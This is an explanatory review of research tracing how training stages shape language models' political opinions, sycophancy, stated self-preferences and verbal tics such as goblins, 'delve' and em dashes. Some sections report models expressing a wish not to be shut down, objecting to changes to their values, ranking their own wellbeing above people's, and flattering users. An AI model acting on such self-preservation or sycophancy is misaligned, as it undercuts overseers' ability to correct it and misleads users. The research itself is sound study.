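Parikh found that a model's brand choices change mostly during DPO. Opinions on contested subjects seem to settle earlier. In the experiments that best separate the stages, SFT changes a model's opinions quickly and substantially, and ordinary preference data usually changes them less. But other assistants often wrote the SFT examples, and later training doesn't fully remove the effects of pretraining, so an opinion may not originate in the stage where it appears. Researchers know much less about what models say they want for themselves, because they have mostly compared models of different sizes rather than different training stages.

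### Early studies pointed to human feedback

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues reported that RLHF made language models express stronger political views and a stronger wish not to be shut down. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, looked at opinions more systematically. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys of Americans by the Pew Research Center, and read off the probability that each of nine models gave to each answer. They then compared the models with 60 groups of respondents, using the score

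$$A = 1 - \frac{W(D_{\text{model}}, D_{\text{group}})}{N-1}$$

averaged over all the questions. Here $N$ is the number of possible answers, and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement of probability that turns the model's answers into the group's. Moving all the probability by one step, say from "a great deal" to "a fair amount", costs 1. If everyone in a group gives the first of four answers, a model that always gives the second scores 0.67 and a model that always gives the last scores 0.

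The table shows some of the results for OpenAI's models and for two from the Israeli company AI21 Labs.

| Model | Training | Closeness to conservatives | Closeness to liberals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | Base | 0.773 | 0.774 | +0.001 |
| text-davinci-001 | Tuned | 0.707 | 0.715 | +0.008 |
| text-davinci-002 | Tuned | 0.748 | 0.767 | +0.019 |
| text-davinci-003 | Tuned with reinforcement learning | 0.683 | 0.721 | +0.038 |
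| j1-grande | Base | 0.800 | 0.786 | −0.014 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta | Tuned | 0.780 | 0.788 | +0.008 |

The tuned OpenAI models were further from both groups than davinci was, and the distance from conservatives grew more. Their answers were also less varied than people's. For example, text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on approving of Joe Biden. But the leaning varied by subject, and text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 expressed conservative views on religion.

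Davinci may have looked politically balanced because it hardly responded to the questions, a problem that led Liu and colleagues to discard base models' multiple-choice answers. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four answers scores 0.5 both with a group that always gives the first answer and with one that always gives the last. Reinforcement learning also can't explain the whole liberal shift in davinci's successors, because half of text-davinci-003's liberal lean was already present in text-davinci-002. OpenAI had trained that model with something closer to SFT, although Janus had wrongly assumed it was a product of RLHF.

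### SFT moves opinions within the first tenth of training

Bhatia and colleagues measured models' opinions at several points in training instead of comparing finished models. They selected 550 questions from a collection written by people in 75 countries, with 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. Each checkpoint answered every question five times in free text, and GPT-4o estimated whether each answer supported, opposed or was neutral toward the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these labels and agreed with 92%.

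They ran SFT on four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3. WildChat made the smallest Llama model more neutral on immigration, while Alpaca made it more supportive. The WildChat shift of 0.38 was essentially complete after 9% of the training steps. These results match the stances expressed in the datasets. Among the examples related to the 11 topics, 72% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

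Some neutral answers, though, are refusals rather than moderate opinions. Of 500 neutral WildChat examples that the researchers examined more closely, 62% were refusals in the style of GPT-3.5, and 38% discussed both sides. So a model trained on WildChat may have learned mainly to avoid the question. SFT still taught it this, but it is closer to a verbal habit than to a view about immigration.

### Ordinary preference data changes less, but not always little

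Bhatia and colleagues next trained their SFT models on two widely used preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using PPO, DPO and SimPO. SimPO is a variant of DPO that has no reference model and mostly stops updating the model once the chosen answer is ahead of the rejected one by a set margin. They concluded that this stage changes opinions little or not at all, because the chosen and rejected answers usually take the same side and differ in things like tone and length.

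To test this explanation, they built a dataset by having a large Qwen model write one answer in favour and one against for each of 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics. The table shows how much the probability of a supportive stance changed with UltraFeedback and with the new dataset when the supportive answer was the chosen one. Both sets of figures appear to be for the smallest Llama model after SFT on WildChat.

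| Method | Data | Abortion | Immigration | Climate action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | UltraFeedback | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.20 |
| PPO | Built to disagree | −0.01 | 0.00 | +0.05 |
| DPO | UltraFeedback | +0.07 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| DPO | Built to disagree | +0.84 | +0.53 | +0.44 |
| SimPO | UltraFeedback | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.27 |
| SimPO | Built to disagree | +0.43 | +0.15 | +0.24 |

The explanation fits the DPO results well. Support barely changed with ordinary data but changed a great deal with the purpose-built data. When the researchers swapped the labels, the probability of opposing abortion rose by 0.90, so DPO can override a stance from SFT.

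"Minimal" is a poor description of the other two methods' effects. On immigration, SimPO shifted the model by 0.18, more than the 0.15 shift from Alpaca that the paper counts as evidence that SFT sets a model's values. On climate action, SimPO's shift was 0.27. Disagreement between the answers can't explain these shifts either, because on both topics SimPO and PPO moved the model slightly more with ordinary data than with data built so that the answers disagree.

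All three methods made the model less neutral on all three topics when it trained on UltraFeedback, by between 0.05 and 0.24. This may be because ordinary preference data favours answers that engage with a question. If much of the neutrality after SFT came from refusals, a general preference for helpful answers would reduce it, even if no pair of answers in the data disagreed about climate policy. This is a guess, but counting refusals and balanced answers separately before and after preference training would test it.

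The learning rate also confounds the comparison between methods. DPO's was 20 times as high as that of the other two, which may account for part of its larger effect. The built data increases the disagreement within a pair and also the number of relevant pairs, because every built pair is about a contested topic and most ordinary pairs are not.

### Balanced examples erase a leaning under SFT but not under DPO

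Liu and colleagues controlled the data more tightly. They used survey questions that divide Democrats from Republicans, and others that divide people by education or religion. They reworded each training question 25 times and gave it one group's majority answer or the other's. They made eleven training sets this way, with one group's share of the answers rising from 0% to 100% in 10-point steps. Every set had the same questions, so only the opinions could make the resulting models differ.

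They trained three base models on these sets in five ways: SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO or GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. When the models answered directly, all five methods exaggerated the majority view on questions covered in training. For example, a model trained on a modest majority of Democratic answers agreed with Democrats at a higher rate than the share of Democratic answers in its data. The models also leaned toward the majority view on questions not covered in training, but less strongly. When they reasoned before answering, their agreement with each group stayed close to that group's share of the data.

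The loss functions account for much of this. Suppose a share $q$ of the examples favour answer $a$ and the rest favour answer $b$. The best solution for SFT is to copy the mixture:

$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \frac{q}{1-q}$$

For DPO, the formula in the previous section gives

$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} \left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Bhatia and colleagues used, the exponent is 10. If a neutral model trains on pairs that favour $a$ 60% of the time, the odds of $a$ become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives $a$ 98% of the time. SFT on the same mixture should leave $a$ at 60%. The main agreement score can exaggerate that majority because it counts only each model's most likely answer. But Liu and colleagues also found exaggeration with the full probabilities, so SFT amplified the majority more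 than this calculation predicts.

When a model that already has a leaning trains on balanced data ($q = 0.5$), the SFT solution is even odds wherever the model started. In the DPO solution, the last factor is 1, so the model keeps the odds of its reference model. Liu and colleagues saw the same contrast in experiments with eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B, whose agreement with Democrats initially ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of SFT on a mixture somewhere between 40% and 60% brought all of them to equal agreement. Balanced DPO left them close to where they had started.

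To remove a leaning with DPO, more than half of the preference pairs must oppose it, and a stronger leaning requires a larger share. With $\beta = 0.1$, a model that gives an answer 90% of the time needs about 55% opposing pairs to return to even odds, and a model that gives it 99.9% of the time needs about 67%. Training a biased model on evenly balanced pairs may therefore barely reduce its bias.

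The order of the stages also mattered. SFT followed by DPO and then GRPO exaggerated the majority least when training began from neutral models, and preserved the existing leaning most when it began from models that had one. After DPO, the model may give the same answer nearly every time, which leaves GRPO few differences in reward to learn from. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 use the same order. Their last stage doesn't reward survey answers, but the result suggests that this stage would be poorly suited to correcting an opinion from SFT.

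Two models with the same opinions can also differ in how easily those opinions change. Liu and colleagues instructed models to ignore earlier instructions and choose the other group's answer. Among two-stage models that ended up agreeing with Democrats, those that were neutral after SFT switched 39% of the relevant answers, while those that already agreed with Democrats after SFT switched 14%. In another test, the researchers scaled down the final stage's change to the weights. Models that had gone from Republican to Democratic then switched 59% of answers back, compared with 1% for models that had been Democratic throughout. This is expected, because partly undoing the last stage should restore some of what came before it, but it shows that the earlier leaning was still recoverable.

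A model can pick up another model's opinions by training on its answers to unrelated questions. Liu and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B "teacher" models with opposite political leanings answer 5,000 questions about common sense, general knowledge or school mathematics, then used the answers to train smaller Llama, Qwen and OLMo "students". On average, the students' opinions differed in the same direction as their teachers', for every student model, type of question and training route. In the previous section, a liking for an animal rarely passed between unrelated models through lists of numbers, and then only weakly. Political leanings may pass more easily because the teachers had trained heavily on opinion questions, or because ordinary answers carry more information than numbers. Removing political questions from an SFT dataset therefore won't necessarily stop a model from picking up the political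 leanings of the model that wrote the answers.

### Some opinions belong to the user

The prompts in all these experiments request an opinion without describing the user. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used a test from Perez's group in which a user gives a short biography, states some views, and asks which of two positions the model supports. A model whose answers didn't depend on the biography should agree with the user about half the time. The table shows how often Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, an open model from Hugging Face, agreed with the user.

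| Model | Base | After SFT | After preference optimisation | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

The base models already agreed with the user about 72% of the time. This agreement is probably sensible prediction rather than flattery, because the next opinion after a paragraph about a conservative from Texas is likely to be conservative.

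Yang and colleagues argue that preference optimisation isn't the main cause of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The table mostly supports them, although DPO added 7 points for Tülu 3. SmolLM3's increase came mostly in midtraining, before SFT. Olmo 3's largest increase, nearly 12 points, came in the final reinforcement learning stage, which added only 1.5 points for Tülu 3. This may be because Olmo 3's last stage, unlike Tülu 3's, includes general chat scored by a judge model, which could reward agreement. This explanation is speculative because it rests on just two models, which differ in many other ways.

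The paper's evidence from training data is less convincing. Yang and colleagues found a direction in each model's activations that made it more or less agreeable, then measured how strongly the training examples pointed in that direction. SFT and preference examples scored fairly similarly, but Olmo 3 was trained on about 17 times as many SFT examples as preference examples, so the researchers concluded that SFT probably gives the model more exposure to sycophancy. But DPO learns from the difference between two answers, so the number of examples is a poor measure of its effect. In all three models' preference data, the chosen answers scored higher on this direction than the rejected ones.

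The choice of test matters here too. Blank and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, found that DPO raised the rate at which Olmo 3 abandoned correct answers from 12% to 32%. Yang and colleagues measured a similar behaviour and found a smaller rise, from 60.5% to 63.8%. They used mathematical and medical questions and challenged the answers with increasingly elaborate objections, eventually including invented justifications and citations. Pressure that strong may hide an effect that appears when a user only asks, "Are you sure?"

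### Reward models bring their own values from pretraining

Pretraining can also influence opinions indirectly, through the reward model. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so it has tendencies before it is trained on any human preferences. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten popular reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They gave each one a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded its score for every token in its vocabulary.

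In earlier work with this method, a Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and a Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Across 27 questions about the best thing, Christian and colleagues found that Llama-based models ranked words about ability and achievement higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships lower. These differences reversed for 27 questions about the worst thing, as expected if the scores reflect values rather than a tendency to score certain words highly whatever the question.

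The same difference appeared in the word probabilities of small Llama and Gemma models, both after instruction tuning and straight after pretraining. To find the words that best separate two models, the researchers used the score

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p)$$

where $p$ is the word's probability under Gemma and $q$ its probability under Llama. The first factor keeps nonsense from dominating. A random string might be a thousand times as likely under one model, but this hardly matters if neither would ever write it. Of about 85,000 tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller tuned models from the two families.

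Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical data. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training but then stayed open. Roughly 100,000 pairs closed the gap between Llama and Gemma, but not the gap between either of them and Qwen. Another group's reward models still showed a clear gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method is designed to preserve the original model's abilities and may also have preserved its values.

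This is good evidence that reward models inherit some values, but weaker evidence about finished assistants. The researchers didn't train an assistant against these reward models, and a small bias in scoring single words might not matter when the model scores a page of advice. If it does matter, comparing checkpoints from each training stage would be misleading, because an opinion that first appears during preference optimisation could still come from pretraining, possibly the pretraining of a different model.

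Pretraining can also have a more direct effect. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares two versions of a model that differed only in the last stretch of pretraining, which used either ordinary web text or text about safety. It reports that the two versions still refused requests differently after the same SFT and DPO, and that the difference persisted with different preference data. The experiment shows that post-training doesn't erase every effect of pretraining, though it tested refusals rather than opinions.

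Post-training also doesn't push every model in the same direction. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, described situations where a personal preference conflicts with a local custom, such as wanting to start eating before the host does. Answers from the tuned versions of Llama and Qwen favored the personal preference more often than answers from their base models did, while tuning had the opposite effect on Mistral and DeepSeek.

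### Do models have consistent wants?

The opinions so far concern public questions. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, also asked models about outcomes for themselves and other AI systems. They gave 23 models pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, from "You receive a pet parrot" to AI systems gaining the right to own property, and required them to choose one. They then tested whether a single ranking could predict the choices. In their model, each outcome $i$ has an average utility $m_i$ and some random variation $s_i$. The choice between outcomes 1 and 2 depends on the gap between their averages, relative to their combined variation:

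$$z = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}, \qquad P(\text{choose } 1) = \Phi(z)$$

The cumulative normal function $\Phi$ turns the gap into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variations are 1, the model chooses the first outcome about 76% of the time.

More capable models fitted this description better. The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of the triples tested. Some of the rankings were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

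Larger models also had more similar rankings, which Mazeika and colleagues suggest comes from overlapping pretraining data. That may be right, but the study compares models by capability, not by training stage, so it can't rule out that the similarity comes from companies training on answers from one another's models.

The result closest to Perez's shutdown finding involves changes to a model's own preferences. The researchers added outcomes in which the model comes to prefer the option it currently ranks lower. Larger models tended to rank these outcomes lower when the reversal was more severe. They may therefore be more likely to say they object to having their values changed, but a low ranking in a questionnaire doesn't show that they would resist the change. Without base and SFT checkpoints, the study also can't show whether this attitude comes from human feedback, as Perez's result would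 suggest, or from the many stories about machines that don't want to be altered.

Later work questions whether a single ranking can describe a model's preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that the inconsistencies in models' choices have a structure that random variation can't explain, even when the prompt and the order of the options stay fixed. For example, a model might compare some policies by the lives they save and others by how fair they seem. Each ranking could be consistent while the combined choices form a cycle, with A chosen over B, B over C, and C over A. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) proposes a stricter test, using seven versions of an outcome that differ in one property, such as the number of people it helps. A coherent model should choose a better version over an unrelated outcome at least as often as it chooses a worse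 version over that same outcome.

A more basic objection is that a consistent ranking may not affect anything else the model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first confirmed that seven recent models made consistent choices. A single ranking predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write competition entries, which were essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. They told the models that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judge models compared the entries written for high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes without knowing which was which.

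| Difference between the prompts | Entry tested | How often it won |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | High-ranked | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort or none | Strong appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | Harmful | 40.5% |

The models could clearly write better or worse, but the outcomes they said they preferred made no detectable difference to their entries. They weren't already writing as well as they could, since a simple appeal for effort improved the entries. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a consistent set of choices isn't evidence of a motive. A defender of *Utility Engineering* could reply that a fictional sponsor is a weak incentive.

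The first reply is partly convincing, but the harmful outcomes used the same fictional sponsor and still affected the writing. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. The worse entries may therefore be a mild form of refusal, which would make post-training the likely source. However, the researchers tested only finished models.

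## How do verbal tics and formatting habits get in?

Verbal habits should be easier to trace than opinions, because a program can count words and bullet points in both a model's answers and its training data. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the conversation needs at that point. A frequent word is therefore not always a tic, since a chemistry answer may need "solution" ten times.

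The clearest public account of a tic's origin comes from OpenAI, which traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a reward in reinforcement learning. The habit then got into the SFT data for a later model. For other habits, researchers usually have only a comparison of checkpoints, a count of training examples or a test of what raters like, and these sometimes point to different stages.

### How a reward produced goblins

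In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked ChatGPT's answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), "goblin" had become 175% more common since the launch and "gremlin" 52% more common. The company didn't think this was alarming at the time.

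Mentions of the creatures increased with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest. Nerdy's system prompt asked for playful language, which explains part of the difference. But mentions also seemed to increase from release to release, so OpenAI suspected that training was strengthening the habit.

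The company used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets. It was meant to encourage a playful style, but it unintentionally favoured metaphors with creatures in them.

Comparing answers to the same task rules out the explanation that some tasks call for goblins. But an answer with a goblin may also be funnier in other ways, and the 76.2% figure doesn't measure how large the advantage was. Training the model again without this reward would be a stronger test, but OpenAI's account doesn't include such a test. The case is still persuasive, because the reward and the usage figures point to the same personality.

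The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet goblins also became more common without it, and by nearly the same proportion. That is what one would expect if training raised the word's log-probability by a similar amount $c$ under any system prompt $s$:

$$\log p_{\text{after}}(\text{goblin} \mid s) \approx \log p_{\text{before}}(\text{goblin} \mid s) + c$$

For example, suppose goblins appear in 1% of Nerdy answers and 0.01% of other answers, and training triples both figures. Goblins then appear in two more of every hundred Nerdy answers, and two more of every ten thousand other answers. Few users would notice the second increase in their own conversations, but it applies to nearly all of ChatGPT's traffic.

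### How the goblins reached the next model

OpenAI describes a feedback loop. A reward for playful style also favours answers that mention goblins, so the model mentions them more often. Developers then reuse some of the model's answers as SFT examples, and the next model can learn the word from them without any reward for it. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's SFT data, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, although most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

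Removing the reward may not be enough. Suppose SFT teaches each new model to mention goblins as often as the previous one did, and reinforcement learning then doubles that rate. If goblins start out in 1 of 10,000 answers, they appear in 8 of 10,000 after three models. Dropping the reward before training the fourth model stops the doubling, but the SFT data still teaches that model to mention goblins in 8 of 10,000 answers unless the developers clean the data too.

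OpenAI did both and retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It launched without the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, bans mentions of goblins, pigeons and all other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

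The stage responsible therefore depends on the model. For GPT-5.4, the best answer is reinforcement learning. For GPT-5.5, a comparison of checkpoints might well show, correctly, that goblins appeared at SFT, but it wouldn't show that a reward had put them in the data. OpenAI doesn't say how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from SFT and how much from its own reinforcement learning, which may still have used the old reward.

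The same thing can happen between companies when one trains its model on answers from another's. Olmo's "serendipity" may have come from an older assistant's text in this way.

### "Delve" and the people who rate answers

Before the goblins, the best-known tic was "delve". In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words that had become much more common since 2020 for no obvious reason, which excluded words like "omicron". They found 21 that GPT-3.5 also overused when it wrote abstracts.

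These words were far rarer in scientific preprints, news text and Wikipedia than in GPT-3.5's abstracts, so the model probably wasn't just copying their frequency from pretraining. Some commentators had suggested that "delve" came from the Nigerian English of the people hired to rate answers. Juzek and Ward found no support for this in a collection of texts from regional varieties of English, though the collection had only about a million words for most varieties.

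In a follow-up study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) gave the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B the first halves of nearly 10,000 abstracts to complete. The verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 uses per million words in the base model to 124.9 in Instruct, and "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4. The comparison doesn't show which training stage caused the increases, because Instruct had been through both SFT and preference optimisation. Juzek and Ward consider preference optimisation the likelier cause, since nobody had linked instruction tuning to overused words. That is a weak reason, given how much SFT changes a model's other habits.

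They also used Instruct to write hundreds of abstracts from the same keywords, and paired one containing many of the words Instruct overuses with one containing few. To rate the pairs, they recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, to resemble the workers AI companies hire. After excluding careless participants, they had about 4,000 ratings, of which 52.4% favoured the abstract with more of these words.

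Even this slight preference could have a noticeable effect. With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO formula from the previous section multiplies the odds of the preferred kind of abstract by

$$\left(\frac{0.524}{0.476}\right)^{10} \approx 2.6$$

That is still far below the 29-fold increase in "underscore", although the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the experiment tested mixtures of words.

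The results for "nuanced" fit the theory less well. It had the largest increase of any word, but raters chose the abstract containing it only 46.6% of the time. In the other pairs, they chose the abstract with more of Instruct's words 54.5% of the time. Juzek and Ward suspect that "nuanced" stood out to participants and put them off, as "delve" seemed to do in their earlier study. If people now recognise these words as signs of AI writing, current raters may not share the tastes of the raters who trained the older models.

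### Lists, length and flattery

Raters often influence an assistant through a reward model, which can favor certain stylistic features more strongly than they do. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested this for length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add one of these features, then rewrite the result to remove it, so both versions were rewrites and differed mainly in that feature.

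The reward models scored the version with a list higher 89.5% of the time and the longer version higher 60.1% of the time. People liked the lists too. But for jargon and vagueness, the models' scores went against the majority of human judges more than half the time.

Some of these preferences may come from the reward models' training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 preference pairs from the data used to train the four reward models they tested. When only one answer in a pair had a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

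The researchers then added training pairs in which the rejected answer had extra jargon, vagueness or another of the features. After retraining, the reward models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and only 3.4 for length, and rose slightly for lists and flattery. So preference data can change a reward model's taste in style. This doesn't prove that the original imbalance created the taste, because new examples could counteract a bias from any source, including the pretraining of the underlying model. The researchers also didn't train an assistant with these reward models.

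A comparison of checkpoints suggests that flattery comes from SFT instead. Besides the tests in the previous section, Yang and colleagues measured what they call social sycophancy. They asked the models for personal advice and had GPT-4o check the replies for habits such as emotional reassurance, avoiding direct guidance and accepting the user's assumptions. The table shows the average percentage of replies with these habits.

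| Model | Base | After SFT | After preference optimisation | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

SFT added 27 to 35 points, while preference optimisation changed the score by no more than 4. The SFT gain is less exact because the base models' scores cover only coherent replies. Raters and reward models could still be partly responsible, because other companies' assistants wrote many of the SFT examples, and those assistants had probably gone through preference training of their own. Reassurance could have spread the way the goblins did, from a reward in one model's training to the examples used to train another.

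Developers can watch for this kind of problem. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production system that tracks length, emoji, formatting and stock phrases in chosen and rejected answers, and again in the model's output after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. This would catch a rise in emoji early, but it would probably miss a rise in mentions of goblins unless someone had listed the word in advance.

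### Denying something that nobody said

Many readers recognise AI writing by sentences that reject one idea to assert another. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) attributes this habit in English partly to advertising copy in the pretraining data, but mainly to raters who like confident answers. The advertising explanation is a guess, which the paper calls plausible but not measured, and the rater explanation rests mostly on research into the word "delve".

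There is better evidence for the Mandarin equivalent of "not X but Y". In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) found that five commercial models used this construction 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as people did. They examined 307 of the models' uses and classed 53% as correct but unnecessary, often because nobody had raised the idea being rejected.

They also compared checkpoints from five families of open models. In all five, the construction became more common at SFT, and it rose again at DPO in the two families with a DPO checkpoint. In Tülu 3, the increase at DPO was about eight times the increase at SFT. However, most of these open models used the construction less often than people do, so the comparison may do little to explain why commercial models overuse it. In OLMo 2, the rise at SFT becomes a fall when truncated answers are excluded.

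The counts from the training data are also weak evidence. The construction appeared in 86 chosen and 75 rejected answers among Tülu 3's roughly 272,000 pairs, and in 253 chosen and 200 rejected answers among OLMo 2's 377,000. Neither dataset showed a clear difference between chosen and rejected answers after adjusting for length and the amount of Chinese text.

The tests of judges are more informative. Peng and colleagues took answers with an unnecessary denial before an assertion and put the assertion first. Three of five reward models preferred the original order in 68% to 77% of comparisons that didn't end in a tie. Claude Sonnet 5.5, acting as a judge, also preferred answers that kept the denial to answers that dropped it, and just as strongly when the denial served no purpose. GPT-6.1 Sol had the same preference, but it was much weaker. Training on such judgments could easily spread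 the habit, but Peng and colleagues didn't train a model to test this.

### Elias, the lighthouse keeper

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, prompted four models from different developers a total of 20,000 times, asking only for a story. Just over half of the stories had a lighthouse, and 26.5% had someone named Elias. 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of 11 stock words, including "clockmaker" and the names Mara and Elara.

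One of the four models was from the Olmo 3 family, so the researchers could search its training data. "Elias" appeared 2.7 times per million words in published novels, 52.7 times in Olmo 3's post-training fiction and 2,428 times in the four models' stories. The researchers then counted the training stories that contained any of the 11 words.

| Dataset | Stories | With a stock word | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
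| SFT | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| DPO, chosen answers | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

Hamilton and Mimno conclude that a few examples had an outsized influence. They speculate that training steers models away from adult content and copyrighted characters, which are common in the other stories, and so towards harmless lighthouse keepers. The higher share in the DPO data does not by itself show that DPO caused the habit, because the researchers counted only the chosen answers. If the rejected answers had just as many lighthouses, DPO would not have pushed the model towards them.

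A simpler explanation may be that the requests differed. Many of the training stories are fan fiction, which users presumably asked for in some detail, while the experiment asked only for "a story". Suppose 5% of the training stories were written for similarly bare requests, and half of those, but no others, have a lighthouse. Only 2.5% of all the training stories would then have one, but a model that copied its data perfectly would put a lighthouse in half of its replies to a bare request. Grouping the training stories by how detailed the request was would test this.

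Models also tend to reuse the same names for experts. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked for short biographies of fictional experts and found "Elena Vasquez" in 66% of Claude Sonnet 4's replies but only 6% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. They interpret the decline as deliberate suppression by Anthropic, but this is a guess, since new training data could also replace one common name with another. Each figure comes from only 30 prompts.

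An earlier finding by Brzozowski fits the goblin story better. Models fine-tuned on text Claude had written about five unrelated subjects used the name "Dr. Elena Rodriguez", an older Claude favourite.

### Dashes and bold type

There is much less evidence about dashes than the amount of discussion suggests. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) had 12 models write essays and counted the long dashes. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1, and two Llama models used none. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.2, but one of them had 17.1, more than any of the models.

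Freeburg's theory is that dashes are a remnant of markdown, the markup for headings, lists and bold type that is common in online text. In this theory, pretraining teaches models to break text into units, and they can still use dashes when a prompt rules out headings and bullets. In the experiment, an instruction to avoid markdown removed nearly all the formatting from every model's output, but GPT-4.1 still used 9.1 dashes per 1,000 words. The same instruction cut Claude's rate to 0.2, so the theory must also include post-training to explain why models differ so much.

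In the study's only comparison of training stages, the post-trained model used fewer dashes and less formatting than the base model, contrary to the popular complaint. The Llama 3.1 8B base model wrote four dashes in about 8,000 words, and the Instruct version wrote none. Headings, lists, bold type and similar formatting fell from 28 instances to 5. Four dashes are too few to support a theory about pretraining, and Meta's post-training may be unusual.

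Other explanations for the em dashes are also guesses. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) suggests that they come from professionally edited prose in the training data, or from a reward for setting ideas apart clearly. Freeburg mentions another proposal, that they come from nineteenth-century books.

Formatting becomes more distinctive after pretraining. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of four models had written a text. When they replaced all the words with placeholders and left only the markdown, the classifier was right 77.7% of the time for Instruct models and 38.5% for their base models, compared with 25% for guessing. The base models were continuing web pages while the Instruct models were answering requests, so the prompts may explain part of the gap. The comparison also can't separate the effects of SFT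 from those of preference optimisation.

### A whole style can pass through SFT

Given the full text, Sun and colleagues' classifier identified the Instruct models 96.3% of the time and the base models 87.3% of the time, so base models from different companies already write differently. Word choice accounts for much of the difference between the tuned models, since the classifier was still right 88.9% of the time after the researchers shuffled the words.

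They then ran SFT on two copies of the Qwen2.5 7B base model, using the same prompts but with answers written by Llama for one copy and by Gemma for the other. A classifier could tell the resulting models apart 98.9% of the time. Because the base model and prompts were the same, the difference must have come from the answers.

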